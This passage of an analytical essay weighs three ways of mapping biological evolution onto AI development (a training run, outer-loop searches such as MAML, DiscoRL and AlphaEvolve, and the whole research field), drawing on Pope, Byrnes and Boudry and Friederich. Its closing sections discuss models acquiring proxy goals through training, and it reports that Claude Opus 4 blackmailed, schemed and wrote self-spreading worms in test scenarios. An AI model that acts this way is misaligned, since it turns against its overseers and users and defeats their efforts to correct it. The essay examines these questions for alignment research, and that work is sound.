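Here θₙ is the set of connection strengths in the bird's brain when it meets predator n, and L is the logarithm of its chance of surviving that meeting. The genes determine the starting strengths, θ₀, and the rule that changes them after each meeting. A small genetic change can thus raise fitness in two ways, and the gradient that selection climbs is their sum:

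gradient of ln F = effect through θ₀ + effect through the learning rule

If the same snake threatened every generation, selection could build a snake detector into θ₀. If the predators changed each generation, a detector for one of them would soon be useless, so Grimmer expects selection to favour generally useful features, such as the ability to find edges in an image, along with a good way to learn the rest. He calls these expectations speculative, but the decomposition shows that the genome can correspond to both the weights and the recipe. Ordinary training changes the weights and leaves the learning rule to the developer, so it resembles only part of what selection does.

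Grimmer also estimates how much language a human lineage has heard. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, an unbroken line of parents and children would have heard 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. But very little of this could have reached the genome, because even at the generous rate of 600 bits per generation, selection could have added only about 300 kilobytes in that time.

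### Genes as adjustable parameters

A biologist can also treat the genome as a set of weights without referring to synapses. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, applies the analogy to gene regulation, the system by which genes switch one another on and off. A cell's regulatory network takes in signals and produces a response. Its connections, binding strengths and thresholds are adjustable parameters, like a neural network's weights. In this analogy, selection is the optimizer, past environments are the training data, and new environments are the test.

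Frank wants to explain how organisms cope with situations their ancestors never met. For example, a brain might recognise only the outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general. He relies on a discovery about neural networks called double descent. As a network gets more parameters, its errors on new data fall, then rise to a peak when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, then fall again. One explanation is that very large networks can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find the simple ones because they take up more of the space of possible parameter settings.

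He predicts that organisms with more complex regulation will generalise better, so yeast should do better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. He also predicts that older circuits will generalise better than recent ones. The article presents no data on either prediction.

Zador thinks a genome generalises because it is too small to store details, while Frank thinks more parameters help it generalise. Both could be right, since a tight size limit and a preference for simple solutions can each prevent a system from memorising its past. But neither has measured this in real genomes, so it is too early to use either account as evidence for how a trained model will generalise.

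Frank's comparison supports the training-run mapping rather well for a bacterium, because the inherited network responds to the environment with no brain in between. In humans, much of the response comes from synapses that change throughout life, and Frank does not discuss this kind of learning. Selection can therefore optimize parameters, as he claims, even though most of the parameters behind a person's thoughts lie outside the genome.

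### In-context learning as a lifetime

The strongest defense of the training-run mapping is that a language model's weights also contain a learning procedure. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, using a method that no programmer had written. One commenter on Byrnes's post therefore matched natural selection with training and the human brain with the trained model. A lifetime then corresponds to the model's processing of a single text. Another commenter argued that training shapes a network's large-scale structure, such as which parts handle vision or language, in roughly the way evolution shaped the regions of the brain.

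Byrnes had considered a similar possibility, in which training produces a model that starts with a lot of knowledge and can keep building on it without further changes to its weights. Such a model would meet all three of his conditions for the evolution analogy, and he conceded that the analogy would then plausibly be acceptable. He called this probably the weakest part of his case, but gave two reasons to doubt that training would produce such a model.

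Training might reward prior knowledge at the expense of learning. Suppose developers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer questions. It can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the subject, and any task of this kind gets easier with more prior knowledge. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome cannot hold terabytes of facts, so the brain had to learn.

But language models have a bottleneck too. The model with 8 billion weights was trained on text that held about 500 times more information than its weights could store. A new document also contains names and events that no earlier text mentioned, and a model predicts the end of the document better if it has learned from the document's beginning. Grimmer's birds face the same pressure when each generation meets new predators, so it is unsurprising that training produced some ability to learn from context.

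Byrnes's other reason is that the model would need to solve the problem of storing knowledge in two ways, using its weights during training and its temporary internal state afterwards. He compared that state to human working memory, which lets a person who has never seen a banana hat understand one immediately by combining familiar ideas. Learning linear algebra, however, requires lasting changes to the brain. One of his critics answered that a model could keep notes in an external memory, and that most people would also struggle to build up new ideas without paper. Byrnes replied that the difficulty was more in organising the knowledge than in finding room for it. Someone who has learned to repair bicycles remembers the relevant fact when a chain slips, whereas notes get harder to use as they grow.

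That exchange was about GPT-3. Later models can work with much longer texts and write notes for themselves, which has weakened the objection about capacity more than the one about organisation.

Still, a person acquires most of their knowledge during life, while a model already has most of its knowledge when it starts reading a text. At about 1 bit of new information per token, a text of a million tokens gives a model about a million bits to learn from, whereas the 8-billion-weight model can hold about 29 billion bits in its weights. A human starts with a genome of at most 6 billion bits, most of which have nothing to do with the brain, and then learns for decades.

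Future systems could change these proportions by continuing to update their weights while in use. One participant in the discussion, who favoured the evolution analogy, thought it would be stronger if training produced a new rule for updating the weights, as evolution produced the brain's rules for changing synapses. They thought it would be weaker if developers simply let gradient descent continue at a lower learning rate, because training would then look more like a person acquiring skills.

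## Do the outer-loop searches used in machine learning work as evolution did?

Machine learning has several methods that search for a better way to learn, but none closely repeats what evolution did. Most adjust a design that people wrote, and each of their trials includes far fewer learning steps than an animal's life does. Pope argues that this difference makes human evolution irrelevant to forecasts about AI. His argument depends on some rough numbers, and newer evidence contradicts one of them.

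### Searching over settings and designs

A hyperparameter search uses the scores of earlier trial runs to choose which settings to try next. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten values for each of five settings would take 100,000 training runs. Developers of large models therefore search with small models and extrapolate. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which says that some aspects of the model's performance were predicted from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. A hundred trial runs at the smallest of these scales would together use 1 per cent of the final run's computation. Natural selection has no such shortcut, because a human brain can be tested only by a human living with it.

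Neural architecture search applies the same method to a network's layout. A program proposes layouts, trains a network with each, and varies the ones that score best. People still supply the building blocks and the training algorithm, so the program searches only over ways to combine the blocks.

Population-based training trains a group of models in parallel, each with different settings. Every so often, the models doing badly copy the weights and settings of a better one, change the settings slightly and continue training. Each copy therefore keeps everything the better model had learned. Natural selection differs in this respect, because a struggling adult animal cannot take over a successful rival's memories.

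### Searching for a good starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Its inner loop begins with weights w and takes one or more gradient steps on a task:

adapted weights = w − α × (gradient of the task's loss at w)

Here α is the inner loop's learning rate. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on further examples of the same task and moves w in the direction that would have improved the result. It then discards the adapted weights and repeats this with other tasks. This is similar to the experiments in which starting weights evolved under selection, except that MAML calculates how w affects later learning instead of trying out mutations.

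The inner loop mattered less than the design suggests. Pope reports that it used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop, and that a later study, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, got about the same performance with almost all of that computation removed. The starting weights already contained features that were useful for every task, so only the network's last layer needed to adapt. The outer loop was meant to find an ability to learn quickly, but it mostly found general-purpose knowledge, which ordinary training also stores in weights. However, the tasks were small and similar, and an animal that has to learn a language or a new landscape can't rely so heavily on features it was born with.

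### Can a search discover a learning algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes argued that people rather than automated search had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but thought it telling that he knew of none with state-of-the-art results. He expected people to invent the learning algorithm behind AGI too.

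One of his examples was temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction using a later prediction. Suppose a game-playing agent expects to score 10 more points, then scores 2 and expects another 9. Its first estimate should have been 11, so the algorithm raises it. In January 2021, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, described a search that started from scratch and rediscovered this method using simple control and grid tasks. When the search started from an existing algorithm instead, it found two variants that also worked on Atari games.

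An earlier attempt, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), had learned a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The researchers trained the rule on toy tasks, then tried it on Atari games. Both results showed that automated search could do more than tune a few settings, but neither strictly refuted Byrnes, since people had invented temporal-difference learning first and the new rules were not yet the best available.

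Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, went further with a method called DiscoRL. A reinforcement-learning algorithm normally contains a formula, written by people, that determines how an agent should change in response to its experience. The researchers replaced this formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which started with random weights, so its first instructions were useless. A large population of agents followed the instructions, each in its own environment. The researchers calculated how a small change in each of the meta-network's weights would affect the agents' performance, and adjusted the weights to improve it. After many rounds, the meta-network had become an effective learning algorithm that could train new agents by itself.

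The first version of DiscoRL learned from 57 Atari games and then worked in two other collections of games without further adjustment. A second version learned from all 103 environments and did well in three games it had not encountered, including the complicated dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied training environments. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The researchers found that some of these were predictions of large rewards, and others were predictions of how random the agent's own choices would become.

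DiscoRL is therefore an exception of the kind that Byrnes had not found in 2021. It also comes close to meeting his three conditions for the evolution analogy. An automated search found the algorithm, the algorithm works with the search switched off, and the researchers had to study it afterwards to learn what it was doing. It is doubtful whether the search did most of the design work, as one of his conditions requires. Lehman (2025), in a commentary on the result, points out that people designed the space of possible algorithms, which had to be wide enough to contain good new ones and smooth enough to search. For a radically different kind of reinforcement learning, people would have to design another space.

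Byrnes also had a general reason to expect failure. He argued that automated design suits very complicated programs that take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple and take a lot of compute. DiscoRL reduces the compute needed, because a rule discovered with small agents also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data. But the evidence comes from games and does not show that a search could find a better way to train a large language model.

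Lehman considers meta-learning "in many ways analogous to human evolution", because in both a slow process designs a faster one. He adds that DiscoRL improves its algorithm through a single sequence of small steps, and doubts that this can produce unlimited innovation. Evolution explores many lineages at once, so DiscoRL resembles evolution more in its two levels than in how it searches.

### Searches that write code

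AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches over computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score the results. According to Google Cloud, an evolutionary algorithm then selects which versions to combine and change again. AlphaEvolve looks more like natural selection than DiscoRL does because it has a population of competing variants. But its language models draw on a great deal of human programming knowledge, so their changes are far from random mutations.

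Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened their training by 1 per cent. The calculation must therefore have taken only about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of a standard language-model component by up to 32.5 per cent. These changes save computation, but the model still learns in the same way. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has also been used outside the company, in one case to make training and running models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast.

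*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* is a more direct test of Byrnes's claim. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as card games. The search again started from human work. According to a published summary, it found a new variant of an existing method that used unintuitive mechanisms and outperformed the best previous algorithms.

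Some searches rely less on human knowledge. Freethink's *New AI improves itself through Darwinian-style evolution* describes one that copies a learning algorithm, changes the copy at random and removes the oldest algorithm from the population, so a lineage survives only if its descendants keep doing well. It isn't yet clear which approach works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there is a severe lack of comparisons.

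| Process | What the outer loop changes | How it chooses changes | What happens to learning within a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genome | Fitter variants leave more offspring | Lost at death, apart from culture |
| Hyperparameter or architecture search | Settings or layout | Scores of trial runs | Usually discarded |
| Population-based training | Settings | Copies better models | Better models' weights live on |
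| MAML | Starting weights | Gradient | Discarded after each task |
| DiscoRL | Learning rule | Gradient | Stays with the agents; only the rule passes to new ones |
| AlphaEvolve | Program code | Test scores and a language model's proposals | Depends on the program |

### Pope's argument from wasted learning

Pope uses the difference between the two loops to explain the sharp left turn in human history. Because nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, ancestral brains could improve gradually for a long time without much knowledge accumulating. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge began to build up, and human abilities grew quickly with little change in the brain.

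In AI training, by contrast, each step builds on the weights left by the previous step, and developers keep the finished weights, so they have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. Pope concludes that a jump with the same cause would require a developer to give the inner process billions of times more optimization than the outer one, and then repeatedly delete the results. Even in MAML, which has two levels by design, the ratio of inner to outer optimization was at most 40.

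A jump could still be dangerous if the ratio were only a thousand, so the absence of a billionfold gap doesn't rule out rapid progress. Pope accepts that progress could be fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He claims only that human evolution provides no evidence for fast progress.

Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning can put some of what a model works out into its weights, because the weight update raises or lowers the probability of each word in the attempt. Natural selection cannot write the location of food into DNA, though it can favour an animal that found the food. The two processes may still look alike, as a commenter on Pope's essay suggested, because the model writes thousands of words, receives a single score and then discards its working.

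### Is culture really 100,000 times faster?

Pope gets this figure by dividing a person's roughly 1.26 billion brain updates by 10,000, which gives about 126,000, and comparing that with one step of selection.

This counts updates as if each carried the same amount of information. It also compares one person's brain with a step in which the whole population takes part. A better comparison would use bits:

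cultural bits per generation = people × updates per person × new bits per update × share passed on

If 10,000 people all learn different things, each update adds one bit, and Pope's share is right, culture gains 1.26 billion bits per generation. That is about 2 million times the 600 bits that selection could add on the generous estimate for human ancestors. But people in the same group learn many of the same things. If together they learn only as much as one person, and each update adds only a thousandth of a bit, culture gains 126 bits, which is less than selection's upper limit of 600.

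Nobody has measured these quantities, so the calculation can't establish a factor of 100,000 or even show which process was faster. History is better evidence, because technology has changed enormously in the last few centuries while the human genome has changed very little. Culture clearly changes much faster than the genome today, but that may not always have been true.

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and until about 12,000 years ago people lived by hunting and gathering, with tools that improved slowly. If culture had run 100,000 times faster than selection for all 300,000 years, or 15,000 generations of 20 years each, it would have made as much progress as 1.5 billion generations of genetic evolution. Culture sped up later, as larger populations produced more ideas and then writing preserved them better. A constant share of one part in 10,000 leaves out these changes, which probably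 account for much of culture's speed.

### Inheritance without genes

Critics of Pope also dispute his account of what happened before human culture. Animals pass on a good deal without changing their DNA. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers transmit hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams that shape the lives of later generations. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. These may help with imitation, though nobody has shown how much knowledge monkeys pass on this way.

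If such channels for passing on learning were already available and useful, it is strange that evolution let so much learning be lost. Perhaps the benefits of passing on more did not outweigh the drawbacks until something else changed. One candidate is culture, viewed as a second evolutionary process in which ideas and practices spread from person to person. Once ideas spread faster than people forgot them, this process could have led to the use of fire, trade and better tools without a large increase in people's ability to learn from others.

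The implications of the human case for AI depend on what caused the jump. If it came from putting a huge amount of previously wasted learning to use, developers can check whether they waste learning on a similar scale. If it came from one particular innovation, an AI system with plenty of capacity might also be missing one step, and its progress could be abrupt once it finds that step. Modern children's unusual ability to absorb culture does not settle which explanation is right, because thousands of generations of living with culture could have selected for that ability.

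A defender of Pope can answer that animal imitation carries little general knowledge without symbolic language. This is plausible, and it supports his view that humans crossed a threshold in what they could pass on. But it also suggests that a single innovation, language, could cause a sudden jump. To reach Pope's conclusion, we would need to understand what caused the human jump and know that this cause does not apply to AI. Even if his comparison of the two loops is right, we do not understand the cause well enough to dismiss the human case completely.

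### What one model passes to the next

Machine learning has its own forms of inheritance. Distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, is the closest to teaching. Pope also calls culture distillation, because each human generation gives the next better material to learn from.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens at about 1 bit per token, they would total 13 billion bits. A model that kept 1 per cent of this would gain 130 million bits, not far below the 156 million (20 megabytes) that selection could have added to the human genome since the split from chimpanzees. The length of the exchanges and the share kept are assumptions, but the estimate shows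 how much information one model could pass to another without sharing any weights.

Developers can also copy a trained model's weights directly into a new model, whereas a genome can't pass an adult's knowledge to a child. Pope wrote in 2023 that developers trained each new AI from scratch, but many recent models are built on earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, presumes that OpenAI built its o-series reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with additional training that used 1 to 30 per cent as much computation as the base model. If so, between 77 and 99 per cent of the computation behind such a model went into training its base model.

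A third form of inheritance is training data that models write or edit. Pope gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which a language model rewrites texts and then trains on the results. He considers repeating this cycle riskier than ordinary improvements in training, because the effects could build up in unexpected ways. He also expects the process to have limits, because a model cannot keep improving in a new field indefinitely without new data from it.

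Even when developers do start from scratch, the waste is limited if models grow quickly. If each model uses g times as much computation as the one before, all its predecessors together used

1/(g − 1)

times as much as the new model. With a hundredfold increase each time, reusing all the earlier computation would add only about 1 per cent. With a doubling each time, it would add 100 per cent. Epoch AI says that OpenAI historically increased training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but that GPT-5 was an exception and used less than GPT-4.5. Pope's point about growth therefore fits some model generations much better than others, although even a doubling is nothing like a gain of 100,000.

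### Experiments cost more than the final run

Pope also doubted that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used in the final training run. Judging by later spending figures, that doubt is probably wrong for AI companies in general.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. It also estimated the cost of final training runs. For most models, it based this on an estimated number of calculations. For GPT-4.5, it instead assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The highest values give a cost of $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The overall spending figures are also uncertain because they come from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year.

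Denain and Wu compared this estimate with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D computation | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D spending per dollar on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

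The other spending includes trial runs, basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so it is not all tuning. For Pope's guess to hold at OpenAI in 2024, tuning would have to make up less than about 11 per cent of this other spending. The threshold could be higher if we count calculations instead of dollars, because experiments often leave chips idle. If experiments used the hardware half as efficiently as final runs, the threshold would be about 21 per cent. Pope was writing about GPT-4, and these figures don't cover its development.

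But the guess can be wrong without undermining his main argument. If OpenAI could have put its whole 2024 research budget into final runs, it would have had about ten times as much to spend on them. That is a large gain, but tiny compared with the billions of updates that Pope says were lost in each generation of evolution. The tenfold figure is also an upper limit on the waste, because researchers carry the results of their experiments into the next model.

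## Is the whole research field the closer counterpart of evolution?

The research field resembles evolution in how it passes on designs, but most of its improvements come from planning, not from selection. In this comparison, each new AI model is an organism that inherits training code, recipes for choosing data, and published methods. Developers, users and investors then decide which of these go into later models.

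### From one developer to the world

Byrnes offers one version of this mapping as a thought experiment. A designer called Ev builds humans on the African savannah because she wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She watches how they do, adjusts the design, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, human learning to training, and adult humans to the finished AI systems. Byrnes doesn't find evolution itself useful for predicting what an AI system will want, so he replaces it with an engineer.

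Another participant in the same debate keeps the analogy to evolution but applies it to the AI industry. Developers discard most of what a model has learned when they start the next one from random weights. But successive models train on much of the same internet text, and older models can help supervise newer ones, so less learning is lost between generations than in most animals.

The mapping also came up in a reply to Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which lists what a developer would have to do to repeat the human jump. The developer would have to give the inner process its billionfold advantage, leave human values out of that process's objective, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this. A commenter answered that the world as a whole already does. Many companies start training runs whose loss function is unrelated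 to human values. Competition for benchmark scores and funding is the outer process, and it is far weaker than the training itself. Some developers probably also test the model thoroughly for safety only after a run has finished.

Pope replied that he does not expect any developer to suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times (5 to 9 orders of magnitude) more computation than all earlier ones. The ends of that range match his estimates of how much faster culture is than genetic evolution and how many times a brain updates in a generation. The commenter thought this was close to a straw man, since a better algorithm or a model that learns by itself could bring important new abilities without such an increase. Pope agreed that such jumps are more likely and said only that they would have a different cause from the human one.

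A rough calculation supports Pope on the amount of computation. Suppose there are ten developers like OpenAI in 2024, each putting about a tenth of its research computation into final training runs. If they pooled all their research computation for final runs, they would have about 100 times as much as any one of them uses for those runs now. The lower end of Pope's range is still 1,000 times higher than that. However, computation may be the wrong measure of what the field wastes. Companies keep many results secret, so they repeat one another's failed experiments, and nobody knows how much faster progress would be if they shared everything.

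In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 essay *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope also rejects the general strategy of putting programmers in evolution's place. He argues that one cause can have different effects in two differently organised processes. More optimization brings more progress in both evolution and AI development, but in AI this predicts only that current trends will continue. It predicts a jump in human history because culture made usable about nine orders of magnitude of learning that had previously gone to waste. This is a good reason not to infer a jump in AI from a general resemblance. The research-field mapping can still help with the narrower question of how much of the field's progress comes from selection.

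### Ten bits from a thousand experiments

The research field's code and methods affect a model's behaviour only through training, just as genes affect an animal's behaviour only through growth and learning. In this respect the field is closer to evolution than a single training run is. But developers also choose the training data, whereas an animal's genome determines little of what it will experience.

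The field's selection step is narrow. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 variations on a training recipe and keeps the best. If each was equally likely to win, the result carries

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

regardless of how much the experiments cost. Trying a million variations would give only 20 bits. Selection alone would therefore be a very slow way to design anything complicated. A recipe that fills one megabyte after compression contains 8 million bits. At one best-of-1,000 choice per day, selection would take about 2,200 years to specify it.

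Developers need far less time because they do not choose their variations at random. Suppose a recipe requires 100 yes-or-no decisions and only one combination works. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, so 1,000 random trials have practically no chance of success. If theory and experience settle 90 of the decisions correctly, only 1,024 combinations remain, and 1,000 different trials have a 98 per cent chance of including the right one. Theory and experience then supply 90 of the recipe's 100 bits of information, and the experiments supply the other 10.

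The measure that Hledík and colleagues use for genomes can be split in the same way:

total information = Σ ψ log₂(q/φ) + Σ ψ log₂(ψ/q)

Here φ is the probability of picking a design at random, q is the probability that researchers propose it, and ψ is the probability that it wins. The first sum measures what the proposals contribute, and the second measures what selection contributes. Picking the best of N independent proposals can multiply a design's probability by at most N, so the second sum cannot exceed log₂ N. The number of experiments does not limit the first sum.

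Mutations arise whether or not they would help, so for natural selection the first sum is roughly zero. All the information about what works has to come through births and deaths, so a limit on selection also limits evolution. Sexual reproduction does give offspring new combinations of proven genes, but those genes were proven by earlier selection. In the research field, a limit on selection applies only to the choice among proposals. It doesn't limit what researchers learn from their experiments, because they can look at how a run failed and use this to design the next one, whereas natural selection carries no information about why an animal died.

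The Price equation also covers deliberate improvement, through its term for the difference between offspring and parents. Suppose two training methods are equally common and score 60 and 70 on some test. If the better one is used in 1.5 times as many later models as the other, selection raises the average score from 65 to 66. If engineers also improve each method by 10 points before reusing it, the average reaches 76. Selection accounts for 1 point of the 11-point gain, and the engineers' changes account for the other 10.

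### Degrees of Darwinism

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection do not specify where variants come from, so a process can satisfy them even if engineers design every variant. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development satisfies them, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that these are only minimum conditions. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which describes populations by properties that come in degrees, such as how accurately organisms copy themselves, how smoothly fitness varies with small changes, and how much success depends on an organism's own features. Species that adapt through small random mutations are typical Darwinian populations. Most computer viruses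 are marginal cases, because they multiply without producing new variants.

AI development differs greatly from typical natural selection in several ways, and Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important. Aircraft designers, for example, use trial and error, but they also know physics and can predict the effects of many changes. Engineers can therefore replace a whole design at once, whereas a lineage of animals usually changes in small steps, each of which has to produce a viable animal.

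Copying between lineages is another difference. An animal gets its genes from its parents, but a developer can take a method from any rival that publishes it, which lets methods spread faster. A gene variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes about 48 generations to go from 1 per cent of an asexual population to half of it. If AI models had one generation a year and developers never copied one another, a method with the same advantage would take about 48 years to spread as far. In practice, rivals can adopt it in their next models. Copying also makes developers more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection between them to act on. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection weakens as lineages become tangled. But bacteria also exchange genes, so copying alone does not distinguish the field from biological evolution.

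Competition between companies has also had very little time to work. At one generation a year, a decade of AI development contains 10 generations, compared with 260,000 since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. There are also few competitors. Suppose there are ten developers, and in each generation half of them fail and the survivors' methods replace theirs. The bound of Hledík and colleagues, if it applies to companies at all, then allows at most 10 bits of information per generation, or 100 bits in a decade. That is enough to select among a few approaches, but not enough to determine their details.

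Finally, models can inherit what earlier models learned, through reused weights or distillation. The research network HUN-REN lists this inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design as advantages that evolving AI systems would have over organisms. Both make the field faster than natural selection but a worse match for the process that produced humans.

### Breeders and markets

Boudry and Friederich think that guided selection matters more than guided variation. This is compatible with the finding that proposals supply most of the information, because good proposals determine how fast a field can progress, while selection influences which traits become common along the way. A dog breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce a gentle breed by not breeding aggressive dogs.

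They therefore compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. People decided what to build and release as GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that then competed. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

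The comparison is less straightforward for a market, where every company selects deliberately but nobody controls the overall result. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards systems that are more autonomous and harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and an airline with poor security could go bankrupt. They cite Pan Am, whose legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its collapse.

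Aviation shows that competition can favour safety, but crashes are easy to see and engineers understand why aircraft fail. AI may lack these conditions. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses and that its internal workings are largely opaque, but they point out that breeders managed without any knowledge of DNA. Yet some of those breeders' potato varieties turned poisonous when dormant genes became active again. Selectors can control only the traits they observe, so deliberate selection may still be partly blind.

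Biologists and AI researchers have since made a similar distinction. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks we are further from an ecosystem than *Evolvable AI* suggests. The research field as a whole currently fits the breeder scenario, with many breeders who copy from one another.

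### When AI systems do the research

No organism has redesigned its own genome and then bred from the result, generation after generation. AI systems that do AI research could do the equivalent. What a model learned in training would help determine its successor's code and data, so the model, which corresponds to the organism in this mapping, would also become a source of directed variation.

Mowshowitz considers this highly analogous to people working out how to teach other people, the process Pope credits with the human jump. Pope sees little similarity, because the brain's architecture changed very little while culture took off, and humans had no way to improve it. He finds a closer parallel to culture in AI systems that look for new training data, but he doesn't expect either process to release as large a reserve as culture did.

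AI systems doing research would help much more by making better proposals than by running more experiments. If they ran a million experiments where people had run 1,000, selection would supply only 10 more bits per choice. The gains from better proposals are harder to predict. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, but a single reported success is a poor guide to the average. It would take about 1,150 such gains in succession to make training 100,000 times faster, and later gains would probably be harder to find.

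The remaining human work limits the speed too. If AI systems take over a share f of the research and finish it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. Pope expects progress to accelerate sharply at around the point where AI systems contribute more than people do. By this formula, research would be only twice as fast when f is one half, and ten times as fast when f is 90 per cent. To reach a factor of 100,000, people could do no more than one part in 100,000 of their former work. Experiments also take time to run, which would lower all these figures. On the other hand, the formula describes a single moment, and each round of research could produce better AI researchers for the next.

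Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own improvement. That is plausible for a single system that controls all its successors. But if many systems copied themselves and nobody controlled how many there were, those that made the most copies would become the most common, whatever they had planned.

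## What does each mapping imply about the goals and abilities of trained models?

Human evolution is a serious warning about the goals of trained models if evolution corresponds to a training run, and a much weaker one under the other two mappings. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception. Under the training-run mapping, this is a case of training producing a system that works against the criterion that shaped it, and a model trained for low loss might do the same.

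Under the outer-loop mapping, it is unsurprising that people use contraception. A developer who chooses a learning rate by comparing test scores doesn't expect the finished model to have high test scores as a goal. The model's goals come from its own training, just as a person's goals come largely from a lifetime of experience.

In the research-field mapping, the AI industry corresponds to evolution. Humans use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproduction, which suggests that models may not have the goals their developers intended. This gap could be smaller than the human one because developers, unlike evolution, know what they want and can test for it. But the industry also selects models for revenue and benchmark scores, so a model could fully meet the industry's criteria and still be bad for its users.

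The rapid rise of human abilities also supports a different prediction under each mapping.

| Fact about humans | Training-run mapping | Outer-loop mapping | Research-field mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use contraception | A trained model may pursue something other than low loss | A model need not want the score by which developers chose its settings | Models may not want what developers intended |
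| Their abilities rose quickly | A model's own reasoning may start to improve it faster than weight updates do | Progress jumps if learning that used to be lost starts to accumulate | Progress speeds up if models start to do the research |

### Many motives for painting a barn

Yudkowsky used the contraception example well before his recent writing on AI. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about genetic fitness, and asks why she made brains that would invent condoms. Creatures that shared her goal would have sex only to reproduce. The comparison is also central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy to human evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats this analogy as the book's main argument against alignment methods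 based on gradient descent.

The book's online supplement also gives a version of the argument that does not mention evolution. In it, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these could get the barn painted. Training rewards the painted barn whichever motive led to it. But the motives would lead to very different behaviour in a more capable AI. For example, one that liked approving looks might find easier ways to get them.

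*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, argues that training tends to produce crude motives because they are easier to reach. Squirrels, for example, hoard food by instinct because evolution could produce that instinct more easily than the ability to plan for winter.

A creature can come to value its crude motives for their own sake. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves your genes better, and to adjust you so that you stay just as attractive to potential mates. Soares would refuse, and he expects most people would too.

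The supplement applies this reasoning to current models in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An AI that wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so only unusual situations can distinguish them. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed, schemed and wrote worms (programs that spread by themselves) in tests that put it in unusual situations. These results show that good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence about what the model wants, because it may have been playing along with the test's story.

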